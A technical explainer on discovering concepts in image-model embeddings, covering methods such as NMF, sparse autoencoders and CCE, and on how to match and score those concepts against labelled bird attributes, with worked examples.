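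Both high and low scores on a component can also correspond to attributes. For example, white birds might have high scores and black birds low ones. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the order could also be reversed. A matching procedure that considers only high scores can therefore miss a good component.

### Adding parts without subtracting

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix:

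U ≥ 0, V ≥ 0

PCA can represent a grey bird as a white bird minus some brightness. NMF only adds concepts together, so if an image lacks part of a concept, no other concept can cancel that part out. This constraint encourages concepts that correspond to parts, and it sets many scores to zero. NMF still allows an image to have several concepts at once, whereas k-means allows only one.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods at a layer near the end of a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. The last column below measures how much the concepts change when a method runs on different subsets of the images, so lower is better.

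| Method | Reconstruction error | Scores equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

PCA reconstructs the embeddings most accurately but returns the least stable concepts, and NMF falls between the other two methods on every measure. None of these measures uses attribute labels.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used discovery method based on NMF. CRAFT collects the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the classifier rather than the labels. It takes random crops of these images because the grey fill around ACE's segments can affect the embeddings, and most modern classifiers were trained on crops. It then factorises the crops' embeddings with NMF. To score a new image, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the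 non-negative scores that best reconstruct the image's embedding.

CRAFT can also use more than one layer to extract concepts. Classifiers gradually merge the images of a class from layer to layer, which can blend several concepts into one that a person can't interpret. The user can then take the 10% of crops that score highest on that concept and run NMF again on those crops alone at an earlier layer, which produces a set of sub-concepts. In an attribute test, this could separate a colour from a pattern that merge later in the network. But a person decides which concepts to split, so a fair comparison between methods would need a fixed rule instead.

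NMF in this form needs embeddings without negative numbers. Many ResNet layers meet this requirement because their last step replaces negative values with zero, but the final embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2 can contain negative values. Stein et al. and Beattie et al. therefore used semi-NMF, which requires only the scores to be non-negative. The concepts can then contain negative numbers and cancel one another when added, which weakens the argument that the method finds parts.

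A small reconstruction error can still change the classifier's prediction, because the constant in the guarantee by Kůr and colleagues can be large. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their embeddings with CRAFT's reconstructions. The classifier then got only 40% of the images in the "train" class right.

FACE adds a second term to the NMF objective:

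½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL( h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ) )

Here h(A) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives to the classes, h(UVᵀ) is the set it gives after the reconstruction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight λ sets how much agreement between the two sets counts. In the tests on ResNet-34, the classifier's top prediction stayed correct for every image in every class.

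The extra term uses the classifier's predictions but no attribute labels, so FACE still counts as a discovery method. The term should favour attributes that help the classifier tell classes apart over those that are visible in the embeddings but irrelevant to the class, which FACE may then miss. FACE also needs a classifier, so testing it on CLIP or DINOv2 would first require training one on their embeddings.

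### Sparse dictionaries

The methods so far usually return far fewer concepts than the embedding has numbers. Dictionary learning can return many more. It assumes that a network stores thousands of concepts in, say, 768 numbers by giving them overlapping directions, and that only a few are present in any one image. With more concepts than numbers, there are endless ways to rebuild each embedding exactly, so the objective includes a penalty that favours using few concepts:

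‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in U)

A larger λ leads to fewer non-zero scores. The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. The number of non-zero scores, called L0, measures sparsity more directly but is harder to minimise.

Archetypal analysis, a closely related method, adds a different restriction by requiring each concept to be a weighted average of real embeddings, as Rocchi and colleagues describe in their overview of the constraints. This suits the present test rather well because the attribute mean is an average of real embeddings, so the restriction never excludes it.

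Classical dictionary learning has to solve a separate optimisation problem to find the scores of each image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this by training a small network to produce the scores in one step. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Given an embedding x, the encoder computes the latents' activations f, and the decoder uses them to build an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU( W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc )

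x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc belongs to one latent, and its dot product with the embedding is high when that latent's pattern is present. The matching entry of b_enc raises or lowers this value, and ReLU then sets negative results to zero, so b_enc acts as a threshold. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when active. These columns replace V, and the activations f replace the scores in U. The vector b_dec is a shared offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back.

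Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

averaged over many embeddings. Beattie and colleagues trained each of theirs on 100 million patches and tried many values of λ. In the standard SAE they selected, an average patch activated 379 of the 16,384 latents.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present, because shrinking the activations a little can lower the loss even when the encoder has activated the right latents. Klotz and colleagues list several SAE variants that enforce sparsity in other ways. An invented example with two birds and K = 2 shows how two of them differ, with latents named only for convenience.

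| Latent | Gull | Wren | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.0 | 0.2 | Gull | Gull |
| Water | 4.0 | 0.3 | Gull | Gull |
| Hooked bill | 1.0 | 0.4 | Wren | Gull |
| Striped | 0.5 | 3.0 | Wren | Wren |

A TopK SAE keeps the K highest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, it drops the hooked-bill latent for the gull and activates it for the wren, because every image must have two active latents. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the highest activations across a whole batch, with an average of K per image. The gull then gets three latents and the wren gets one, which matches the birds better, but the latents kept for each image now depend on which other images are in the batch.

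JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents directly. If the threshold for "striped" were 0.4 in this example, the gull would count as striped too. Separate thresholds seem useful for attributes because a subtle pattern may change an embedding much less than a colour does.

Matryoshka SAEs change which latents have to work together. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. During training, the SAE must rebuild the embedding several times over, using only its first m latents for various values of m:

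Σₘ ‖x − x̂₀:ₘ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x̂₀:ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Beattie and colleagues drew ten values of m at random for each training step. The early latents take part in almost every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards general concepts, while later ones can specialise. The nesting is meant to address two common faults of SAEs.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several latents divide up what people would call one concept. An SAE may have separate latents for striped wings, striped bellies and striped heads instead of a single latent for "striped". Each may be active only on striped birds and still miss most of them.

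Feature absorption is a subtler fault, in which a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept because more specialised latents cover them. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "white" and another for "egret". Every egret is white, so reconstructing an egret's embedding would take both latents. If the direction of the egret latent changes to include whiteness, one active latent is enough, and the sparsity penalty falls. The "white" latent then stays at zero for egrets but still activates for gulls and swans. A person who looked only at its highest-scoring images would see white birds and not notice that egrets were missing.

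Klotz and colleagues mention a third fault, feature composition, in which concepts that often occur together merge into a single latent. If most hooked-billed birds in the collection are seabirds photographed over water, one latent for the whole scene may be more efficient than two separate ones.

Splitting and absorption follow from the objective and don't necessarily mean that training went wrong. The SAE is trained to reconstruct embeddings from few latents, and specialised latents do this well. A Matryoshka SAE penalises absorption more. When the loss uses only the first 100 latents and "egret" is number 5,000, the "white" latent has to be active for egrets too, or the reconstruction gets worse.

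Dictionary size also affects splitting, since a larger dictionary has room for more specialised latents. Rocchi and colleagues warn that small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or training can produce very different sets of concepts with similar reconstruction errors. A single trained SAE is therefore weak evidence about whether the method in general can find an attribute.

### Searching for a whole attribute at once

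Stein and colleagues proposed Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), which searches for groups of related concepts, such as all the colours together. The idea came from the attribute means. They took CLIP embeddings of single objects in three colours and three shapes from CLEVR, subtracted the overall average, and averaged the embeddings for each colour and each shape. The colour directions were roughly at right angles to the shape directions, but two colour directions, or two shape directions, were not at right angles to each other. They found a similar pattern for the colours and sizes of birds in a subset of CUB.

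PCA puts every pair of concepts at right angles, including red and blue. Clustering, NMF and ordinary dictionary learning don't require right angles anywhere. CCE requires them between attributes but not within one:

1. Choose a random subspace with a small number of dimensions, and project all the embeddings into it. In matrix form, the embeddings Z become ZP, where the columns of P are at right angles and have length 1.
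2. Group the projected embeddings into K clusters with spherical k-means, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and turn the subspace slightly so that they become tighter and further apart.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles. Treat the K cluster centres as the values of one attribute, such as red, green and blue.
5. Remove this subspace from the embeddings by replacing Z with Z − ZPPᵀ.
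6. Start again with what is left, until there are M groups of concepts.

Step 3 uses the silhouette score. For one image, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and well separated. On its own, the silhouette score can favour a subspace in which the clusters score well but don't correspond to groups in the full embeddings. Stein and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps each cluster centre, mapped back to the full space, close in direction to the average full embedding of the same images. Without this term, the average cosine similarity between the discovered concepts and the attribute means on CLEVR fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

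Removing each subspace after finding it can help CCE find weaker attributes. If objects form much clearer groups by shape than by colour, ordinary clustering may return shapes every time it is run. CCE removes the shape subspace after finding it, so the next round is based on the remaining differences.

The theoretical argument for the method is less convincing than the algorithm. Stein and colleagues prove that the pattern of right angles will appear, with high probability, if every combination of colour and shape has its own random embedding in a high-dimensional space. But the embeddings of red cubes and red spheres would then be unrelated, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a network has a consistent direction for red.

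The proof also assumes that all combinations of attributes are equally common, which is not true of real birds. If most of the white birds in a collection are large, the averages for "white" and "large" are computed from many of the same photographs, so they point in more similar directions. Removing the subspace for colour then removes part of the information about size. Imbalance within a single attribute can also cause errors. When Stein and colleagues deleted some of the red objects from CLEVR, the discovered direction for red moved away from the true one.

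CCE requires both K and M in advance, and K is usually the same for every attribute. The listed settings for the full CUB collection, K = 20 and M = 5, give 100 concepts in five groups, although CUB has separate colour attributes for many body parts. The method also assumes that each image has exactly one value per attribute, which is true of a red cube but not of a black-and-white wing. The extra computation is modest for a collection of this size. CCE took about 207 seconds on CUB, compared with less than a second for PCA.

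### Proposals from 2026

Two recent methods keep the sparse dictionary but change other assumptions. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary SAE processes each patch separately, so shuffling a photograph's patches before training would not change the loss. But neighbouring patches usually show the same object or surface, and their embeddings reflect this. Because the loss does not favour consistency between neighbours, a latent for grass can fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activate instead.

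Their Spatial-SAE divides the activations for each patch i into a smooth part sᵢ, which should resemble that of the neighbours, and a local part rᵢ for edges and small objects. Besides the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, the loss contains

(μ/2) · [ Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ]

The sums with wᵢⱼ run over pairs of neighbouring patches. Differences between neighbours' smooth parts raise the loss, and differences between their local parts lower it. The κ term stops the local part from growing without limit. The encoder estimates the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours alone, then uses the local part to account for what remains.

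With this change, the best latent for each labelled category came closer to a linear probe on DINOv2 embeddings of ADE20K images, for all four types of SAE that the team tried. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in details that change quickly from one patch to the next. ADE20K mainly labels objects and their parts, so the benefit for colours and patterns is uncertain. The change might well help with a striped belly that covers many patches, but a small eye-ring would depend on the local part.

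The other proposal addresses the differences between training runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that these differences arise partly because the encoder computes scores in a single step, which often doesn't find the best scores for the current dictionary. In a test on artificial data with 3,072 known concepts, they kept a standard SAE's trained dictionary but recomputed the scores by optimisation, which raised the correlation with the true scores from 0.83 to 0.98.

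Their method, ConSDL, therefore returns to classical sparse coding and has no encoder. For each embedding x, it searches for non-negative scores u that minimise

½‖x − Vu − b‖² + λ‖u‖₁

where b is a common starting point, like b_dec in an SAE. It then recalculates the non-zero scores without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage, and uses them to update the dictionary. A further penalty applies when two very similar concepts are active for the same image. This penalty turned out to matter a great deal: on CLIP, a version without it produced 5,564 duplicates among 12,288 concepts, and the full version produced one.

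Across two vision and two language models, ConSDL's concepts agreed better between runs than those of six SAE variants. Agreement was 1.9% higher than the best variant's for the directions and 13.3% higher for the scores. ConSDL trains more slowly because it optimises the scores separately for each embedding.

A method that finds consistent concepts between runs can still split a broad concept into narrower ones when its dictionary is larger. In a small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one concept responded to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six concepts corresponded to it, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Choi and colleagues see this as a strength, because the finer concepts are meaningful and reappear from run to run. The larger dictionary might score higher on a test that looks for attributes of body parts, but lower on one that looks for a single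 concept per broad attribute.

### Which assumption suits which attributes

None of the methods' assumptions fits every attribute type. The last column of the table lists expectations to test, based on each method's assumptions.

| Method | Main assumption | Attribute structure it suits |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each segment shows exactly one concept | Distinct textures and parts that fill a segment; not size |
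| PCA | Concepts vary a lot and are at right angles | A few strong attributes with two opposite values, such as light and dark |
| NMF (CRAFT) | Concepts add up and never cancel | Parts and surfaces that can appear together |
| FACE | As NMF, and concepts preserve the classifier's predictions | Attributes that help to separate the classes |
| Sparse dictionaries and SAEs | There are many concepts, few of them present at once | Specific attributes, such as the colour of one body part |
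| Matryoshka SAE | General concepts come before specialised ones | Broad attributes with narrower versions, such as "striped" and "striped wing" |
| CCE | Each attribute has its own subspace, with one value per image | Balanced sets of exclusive values, such as the colours of plain objects |
| Spatial-SAE | Neighbouring patches usually share concepts | Colours and textures that cover a continuous area |
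| ConSDL | As sparse dictionaries, but with scores optimised for each embedding | Fine-grained attributes that should reappear in every run |

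## Matching concepts to attributes and scoring the match

Once the discovery method has finished, the test uses the attribute labels again. With 4,096 concepts and 112 attributes, it has 458,752 possible pairs to consider. For each pair, it compares the concept's scores on the photographs with the attribute's yes-or-no labels for the same photographs. The result depends on how one measures the match and which pairs one then keeps.

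*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 published ways of checking what a unit responds to all amount to comparing two such lists. For example, asking volunteers whether a unit's top images show stripes measures what share of the strongly activating images are striped. This test doesn't detect striped images that leave the unit inactive, so it misses feature absorption.

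### The scores and what each one rewards

**ROC-AUC** is the measure behind the earlier figures for "white", the chance that an image with the attribute outscores one without it:

ROC-AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / (n₁ × n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images with and without the attribute. The score depends only on the order of the images, so it needs no threshold and works for any discovery method. Beattie and colleagues use a variant called selectivity, 2 × |ROC-AUC − 0.5|, which gives a concept that ranks all the striped birds last the same score as one that ranks them first, so the arbitrary signs in PCA don't affect it. They used selectivity to find wing features that separate butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. In each of three pairs, three to five of the top five features corresponded to traits that specialists already use to tell the two subspecies apart.

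**Average precision** is also based on sorting the images by score. At each image that has the attribute, one calculates the share of images so far that have it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only three striped birds come first, second and fifth, it is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. Mistakes near the top of the list lower the score the most. Some papers call it AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

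**F1** needs a yes or no from the concept as well. An SAE latent fires on an image if its activation is above zero, and other methods need a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of the images it fires on that have the attribute, and recall is the share of the images with the attribute that it fires on. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation.)

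**Overlap with a segmentation mask** is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the concept and the label cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Network Dissection used this score. For the same two areas, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so IoU and F1 rank candidates in the same order, and an F1 of 0.67 is an IoU of 0.50. Using a mask rules out many accidental matches. For example, a concept for water may match the label "white" across whole photographs of gulls, but the water and the gull cover different pixels.

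*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tested SAE latents from CLIP against the outlines in ADE20K. It scored each latent's patch activations by average precision over many thresholds, and the mean over 150 categories was 0.40. Scores were lower for small objects because the patch grid is only 16 by 16. CUB doesn't outline stripes, but it records where the belly is, so one could at least check whether the patch with the highest activation is near the belly.

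**Cosine similarity to the attribute mean** measures how closely a concept's direction matches that of the average embedding of the images with the attribute. It does not depend on how individual images rank. The average also contains whatever else those images share, such as water.

**The loss of a one-variable probe** measures how well the concept's score alone predicts the label. Beattie and colleagues fit a logistic curve for every combination of latent and label,

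probability of the attribute = σ(wz + b)

where z is the latent's activation, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The loss L is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). They report R = 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the loss of a probe that ignores the latent and always predicts the attribute's overall frequency. R is 0 if the latent doesn't help and 1 if it predicts perfectly. This score uses the strength of the activation, and w can be negative, so the sign of the concept doesn't matter.

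These scores can disagree badly. Beattie and colleagues compared k-means, PCA, semi-NMF and a standard SAE on ADE20K, using DINOv3 embeddings. The 16 highest-scoring patches for a k-means concept usually had the same label, which gave k-means the highest purity (0.80, against 0.75 for the SAE). Someone who judged the methods by their top images would therefore have picked k-means. But its R was 0.001, against 0.44 for the SAE, probably because each of its 16,384 clusters contains a small, uniform piece of a category and misses the rest.

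Stein and colleagues' results for CLIP embeddings of CLEVR's coloured shapes show another reversal. Dictionary learning's directions were closer than PCA's to the attribute means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 against 0.58. But PCA separated the three colours far better, with ROC-AUCs of at least 0.97, against 0.76 to 0.80 for dictionary learning. The same reversal appeared with a vision transformer.

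The explanation seems to be that dictionary learning found combinations of attributes. Its best directions for "red cylinder", "green cylinder" and "blue cylinder" had ROC-AUCs of 0.995 or more. If the directions for "red" and "cylinder" are at right angles, a direction midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. It is close to the attribute mean for "red" but ranks red cubes poorly. Cosine similarity is therefore a useful second measure, but the test also needs a measure calculated from the images.

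### What prevalence does to each score

Attributes differ greatly in prevalence, the share p of images that have them. A rule that says "yes" to every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Predicting "yes" for every image gives an F1 score of 0.67 for an attribute present in half of the images and 0.04 for one present in 2% of them. With CUB's image-level labels, it gives 0.24 for a yellow breast and 0.05 for a needle-shaped bill.

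The distortion isn't limited to useless rules. Suppose that a concept fires on 80% of the images with its attribute and on 5% of the others, whatever the attribute's prevalence:

| Prevalence | F1 of always "yes" | F1 of the concept | Correlation with the label | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

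The concept separates the images equally well in every row, but its F1 falls by more than half. Raw F1 therefore can't show that a method recovers common colours better than rare patterns. Average precision has a similar problem, because a random order scores about p. Beattie and colleagues found that the best latents for fish body parts had higher average precision when the part covered more patches. They suggest that rare parts are harder to learn, which is plausible, but average precision would rise somewhat with coverage even if every part were learned equally well.

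ROC-AUC stays the same in the table, so it is the natural choice for comparing attribute types. But it has a weakness with rare attributes, which Oikarinen and colleagues showed with two tests. They took units with a known best label and either deleted half of the label's positive images at random or added about as many again. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on vision and language models and counted how often each of 18 scores fell by more than 0.001.

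F1 fell for 94% of units when labels were missing and for nearly all when there were extra ones. Correlation did slightly better. ROC-AUC, computed as in this test by ranking the unit's activations against the labels (listed as "inverse AUC"), fell for only 53% of units when half of the labels were missing. Deleting half of the labels is like testing a concept twice as broad as its attribute. If an attribute is present in 2% of the images, a concept that fires on all of those and on an equal number of others has an ROC-AUC of 0.99 but a precision of 0.50. A latent for stripes anywhere on the bird could thus get a very high ROC-AUC for a rare kind of striped belly.

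In a further test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose meaning is known, such as a classifier's output units, and checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and this version of ROC-AUC 0.76, where 1 is perfect. This test mixes labels with different prevalences, which disadvantages some scores. An attribute test compares many concepts against one label at a time, so the prevalence is the same for every candidate.

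It makes sense to report ROC-AUC when comparing attributes, and to add precision and recall for each match. If a study gives only F1, readers can compare it with 2p/(1 + p), the F1 from labeling every image as having the attribute, where p is the fraction of images that have it.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

The simplest rule matches each attribute to the concept with the best score. Klotz and colleagues call their version one-to-one matching, but several attributes can share a concept. This makes the rule lenient, since a single concept for "yellow" could count as a match for a yellow belly, a yellow breast and a yellow throat. The rule is also strict, since it ignores every concept except the best one for each attribute.

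A true one-to-one assignment lets each concept serve only one attribute. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total score, which isn't always the one that starts with the best pair. In this invented example, the numbers are F1 scores:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Yellow breast | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Picking the best latent for each attribute separately assigns latent 1 to both the belly and the breast. Taking the best pair first gives latent 1 to the belly and leaves the breast with a score of 0.30, for a total score of 1.10. The Hungarian algorithm gives latent 2 to the belly and latent 1 to the breast, for a total score of 1.45.

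*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses this kind of assignment on artificial data, where the true directions are known and distinct. It also suits plain objects, since "red" and "green" should have separate concepts. It may be unfair on CUB, where the attributes overlap heavily. For example, most birds with a yellow belly also have yellow underparts.

Other rules let several concepts stand for one attribute. K-sparse probing, which Chanin also examined, selects k latents and fits a logistic regression to them. The fitted weights can be negative, so a probe could subtract a "striped wing" latent from a "stripes" latent. But the labels then help to build the concept, and with a large k this becomes an ordinary supervised probe. The remaining option is a coalition, a small group of latents that counts as firing whenever any member fires.

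### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Finding the best coalition by trying every combination is impractical, as there are more than 11 billion groups of three among 4,096 latents. Taking the three latents with the best individual scores is quick, but they may all fire on the same birds. Klotz and colleagues instead build the coalition one latent at a time with a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It works with yes-or-no values throughout:

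1. Set the residual to the attribute's labels, so that it contains every image still to explain. Set the approximation to "no" for every image, and start with an empty coalition.
2. Compare every latent with the residual and select the one with the highest Fβ, a version of F1 that can favour precision.
3. Remove from the residual every image on which the selected latent fires.
4. Add those images to the approximation. The approximation is now the union (logical OR) of all the latents selected so far.
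5. Compute F1 between the approximation and the original labels. If it hasn't improved, stop and leave the new latent out.
6. Otherwise, add the latent to the coalition and return to step 2, up to a maximum of k latents.

The formula for Fβ is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score equals F1 when β = 1, and a smaller β gives more weight to precision. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5. Low recall is acceptable at first because later latents can capture the missed positives, but the procedure cannot remove false positives.

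In a hypothetical set of ten photographs, numbers 1 to 4 show striped bellies. Latent A fires on photographs 1 and 2. Latent B fires on 3, 4 and 5, although number 5 shows a plain bird.

| | Fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

In the first round, A has an F0.5 of 0.83 and B has 0.63, so FBMP selects A. The residual shrinks to photographs 3 and 4. B now scores 0.71 against the residual and A scores zero, so FBMP selects B, and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The procedure then stops because the residual is empty and any further latent could only add false alarms.

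To see why β matters, suppose that a third latent, C, fires on all four striped bellies and on three plain birds. Its F1 is 0.73, higher than that of A or B. With β = 1, FBMP would select C first and stop at 0.73, because C already covers every striped belly. With β = 0.5, C scores only 0.63, so FBMP would select A first and the result would again be 0.89. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern on CUB, where β = 1 gave a good match after one latent but soon stopped improving.

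The procedure can also make a poor choice. Suppose latent D fires on photographs 2, 3 and 4, all striped. After FBMP selects A, photograph 2 is no longer in the residual, so it counts against D as if it were a false alarm. D and B then tie at 0.71, although A and D together would match the labels perfectly.

Klotz and colleagues write AND in their formula for the final score, but their algorithm uses OR. Anyone who reimplements the method should use OR, because no photograph in the example above activates both A and B, so AND would give a score of zero.

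Combining latents with OR can repair only some failures. It works if a method has split "striped belly" into separate latents for sparrows and for hawks, since a bird has the attribute if either latent fires. Klotz and colleagues also motivate coalitions with a case where one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly region. Combining those two with OR would produce a match on nearly every bird with a visible belly. Requiring both to fire would still wrongly include a bird with striped wings and a plain belly. The two latents would have to be active on the same patch of the image, which a match based on whole-image embeddings can't check.

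Larger coalitions also make it easier to match an attribute for the wrong reason. If an attribute belongs to three species, three species detectors could cover it completely without any of them responding to the attribute itself. Limiting coalition size helps. Klotz and colleagues set the limit at k = 3, beyond which scores hardly improved. When they allowed up to 20 latents for a TopK SAE trained on CLIP embeddings of CUB, half of the attributes used five or fewer. They suggest that attributes needing more than ten haven't really been learned.

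Selecting latents in sequence clearly works better than taking those with the best individual scores. In a test on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects, coalitions of up to ten latents chosen sequentially by FBMP from a 256-latent Matryoshka SAE scored 0.34. The ten latents with the best individual scores reached only 0.08. Both figures are F1 scores minus the score of an untrained SAE.

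### Why the best of 4,096 looks good by luck

Suppose that none of the concepts has anything to do with an attribute. Each one's ROC-AUC is then 0.5 on average, but it varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀) ]

With 4,096 independent concepts, the luckiest lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. For 2,500 photographs, that gives roughly:

| Photographs with the attribute | Standard deviation of one concept | Best of 4,096 |
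|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.73 |

Picking the best of many concepts makes the chance level of ROC-AUC depend on an attribute's prevalence, although the chance level for a single concept doesn't. Chance raises the scores of rare attributes the most, which could hide a real difficulty in recovering them. Coalitions of concepts can fit chance patterns in the labels even more easily.

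Pairing concepts with attributes on one set of photographs and scoring the pairs on another removes this advantage, because a concept that was paired by chance scores about 0.5 on average on the second set. Every choice that uses the labels should be made on the first set, including the threshold, the members of a coalition and the sign of a concept.

Choi and Lim followed this procedure with an SAE trained on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet. For each attribute, they picked the latent with the highest average precision on the training images and the threshold that gave that latent its highest F1 on those images. They reported average precision and F1 on test images. The average F1 was 0.81 for facial attributes in CelebA and 0.57 for textures in DTD. This gap doesn't establish that textures are harder to match, since each of DTD's 47 textures accounts for only about 2% of the images and some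 facial attributes are far more common.

Scoring on separate images keeps chance matches found during the search from inflating the score, but a direction can still score well for other reasons. Random directions did well on "white" because they partly pick up structure in real embeddings, and that structure is also present in new photographs.

The number of attributes also affects how reliable the score is. Chanin repeated several tests on one SAE for a language model, changing only the random seed of the test. With five labelled datasets and a single latent per label, two scores had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. Using 113 datasets and fitting the probes more carefully reduced this to 0.004. Retraining the SAEs added more noise. When Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, a different one scored best on the five-dataset test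 for each seed. These results come from text, but a vision test that averages over a dozen attributes is probably no more reliable.

### The dispute over on and off

FBMP ignores how strongly a latent fires, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 5. Klotz and colleagues chose this deliberately. If a latent responds weakly to spotted bellies and strongly to striped ones, its activation strength encodes two concepts, and they think a test of whether latents correspond to single concepts should penalise such a latent.

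When Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring methods on units with known meanings, scores that use the full activation did somewhat better than yes-or-no scores. They suggest that turning activations into yes or no discards useful information, and that no single threshold works well for all units. But their result covers mostly ordinary units, which have no obvious "off" point, so the researchers counted a top percentage of activations as "on". SAE latents are exactly zero on most images, so zero is a natural threshold, though an imperfect one because a TopK SAE also activates some latents that barely apply.

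Klotz and colleagues replaced FBMP with non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that also builds a coalition step by step but uses the strength of each activation. On COCO, this method was competitive with FBMP for small and medium dictionaries but fell behind for the largest. On CUB, its scores were close to the untrained baseline, and below it with only one latent per attribute. FBMP's latents also responded more reliably at almost every dictionary size when an image was edited to change a single attribute.

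This favours FBMP for SAEs, but the comparison isn't neutral. Both measures, as Klotz and colleagues define them, treat latents as on or off, and FBMP selects latents to raise F1. The other method selects them for a purpose that neither measure captures. Scoring both sets of coalitions with ROC-AUC on held-out photographs would be fairer.

The choice is easier in a test that covers several kinds of discovery method, because a firing threshold of zero has no special meaning for some of them. PCA and CCE give nearly every image a nonzero score, so they need either a threshold chosen on the pairing images or a score that doesn't use a threshold.

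### Naming concepts automatically

One can also name every concept and compare the names with the list of attributes, instead of searching for the concept that best fits each attribute. A common way to name a concept uses CLIP, which embeds both images and phrases. This method compares the images that activate the concept most with a list of phrases and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar. The other way is to show the images to a language model that accepts pictures and ask what they have in common.

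CLIP similarity takes little compute but is weak evidence of a match. Choi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.71 between their latents' activations and CLIP's similarity to the matching label, but the latents came from CLIP, so the comparison is partly circular.

Language models produce more flexible names, but these may be too general. Stein and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top 20 images of each concept, asked it to caption each image, and then asked for a specific name that covered what the images shared. For concepts from CUB, the names included "Wrens", "Birds with food in their beaks" and "Birds". Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so "Birds" would match the top images perfectly.

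Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, test a concept's name by using it to predict which images activate the concept. A language model receives images that activate the concept and images that don't, and proposes a name. A language model then gets only the name and new images, and decides whether the name applies to each one. The researchers compare these answers with the concept's actual activations. In a collection of bird images, a name like "Birds" would fail because it applies to every image, including those that don't activate the concept.

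The method was checked using concept directions trained on labelled attributes of computer-generated faces, with DINOv3 embeddings. The true attribute names predicted the activations with an F1 of 88.2%, and the generated names reached 85.2%. For SAE latents, which have no known correct names, the best results were between 67% and 71% on synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images. These lower figures could mean that the names are poor or that many latents have no simple meaning, and the score can't distinguish the two.

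On the faces, increasing the number of example images from one to 24 raised F1 from 48% to 61%. Including images that did not activate the latent also helped, since they show what the name should exclude. For tissue and satellite images, examples from a wide range of activations gave better names than the most strongly activating ones. For instance, one latent for pale staining activated most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but would mislead anyone trying to name the latent.

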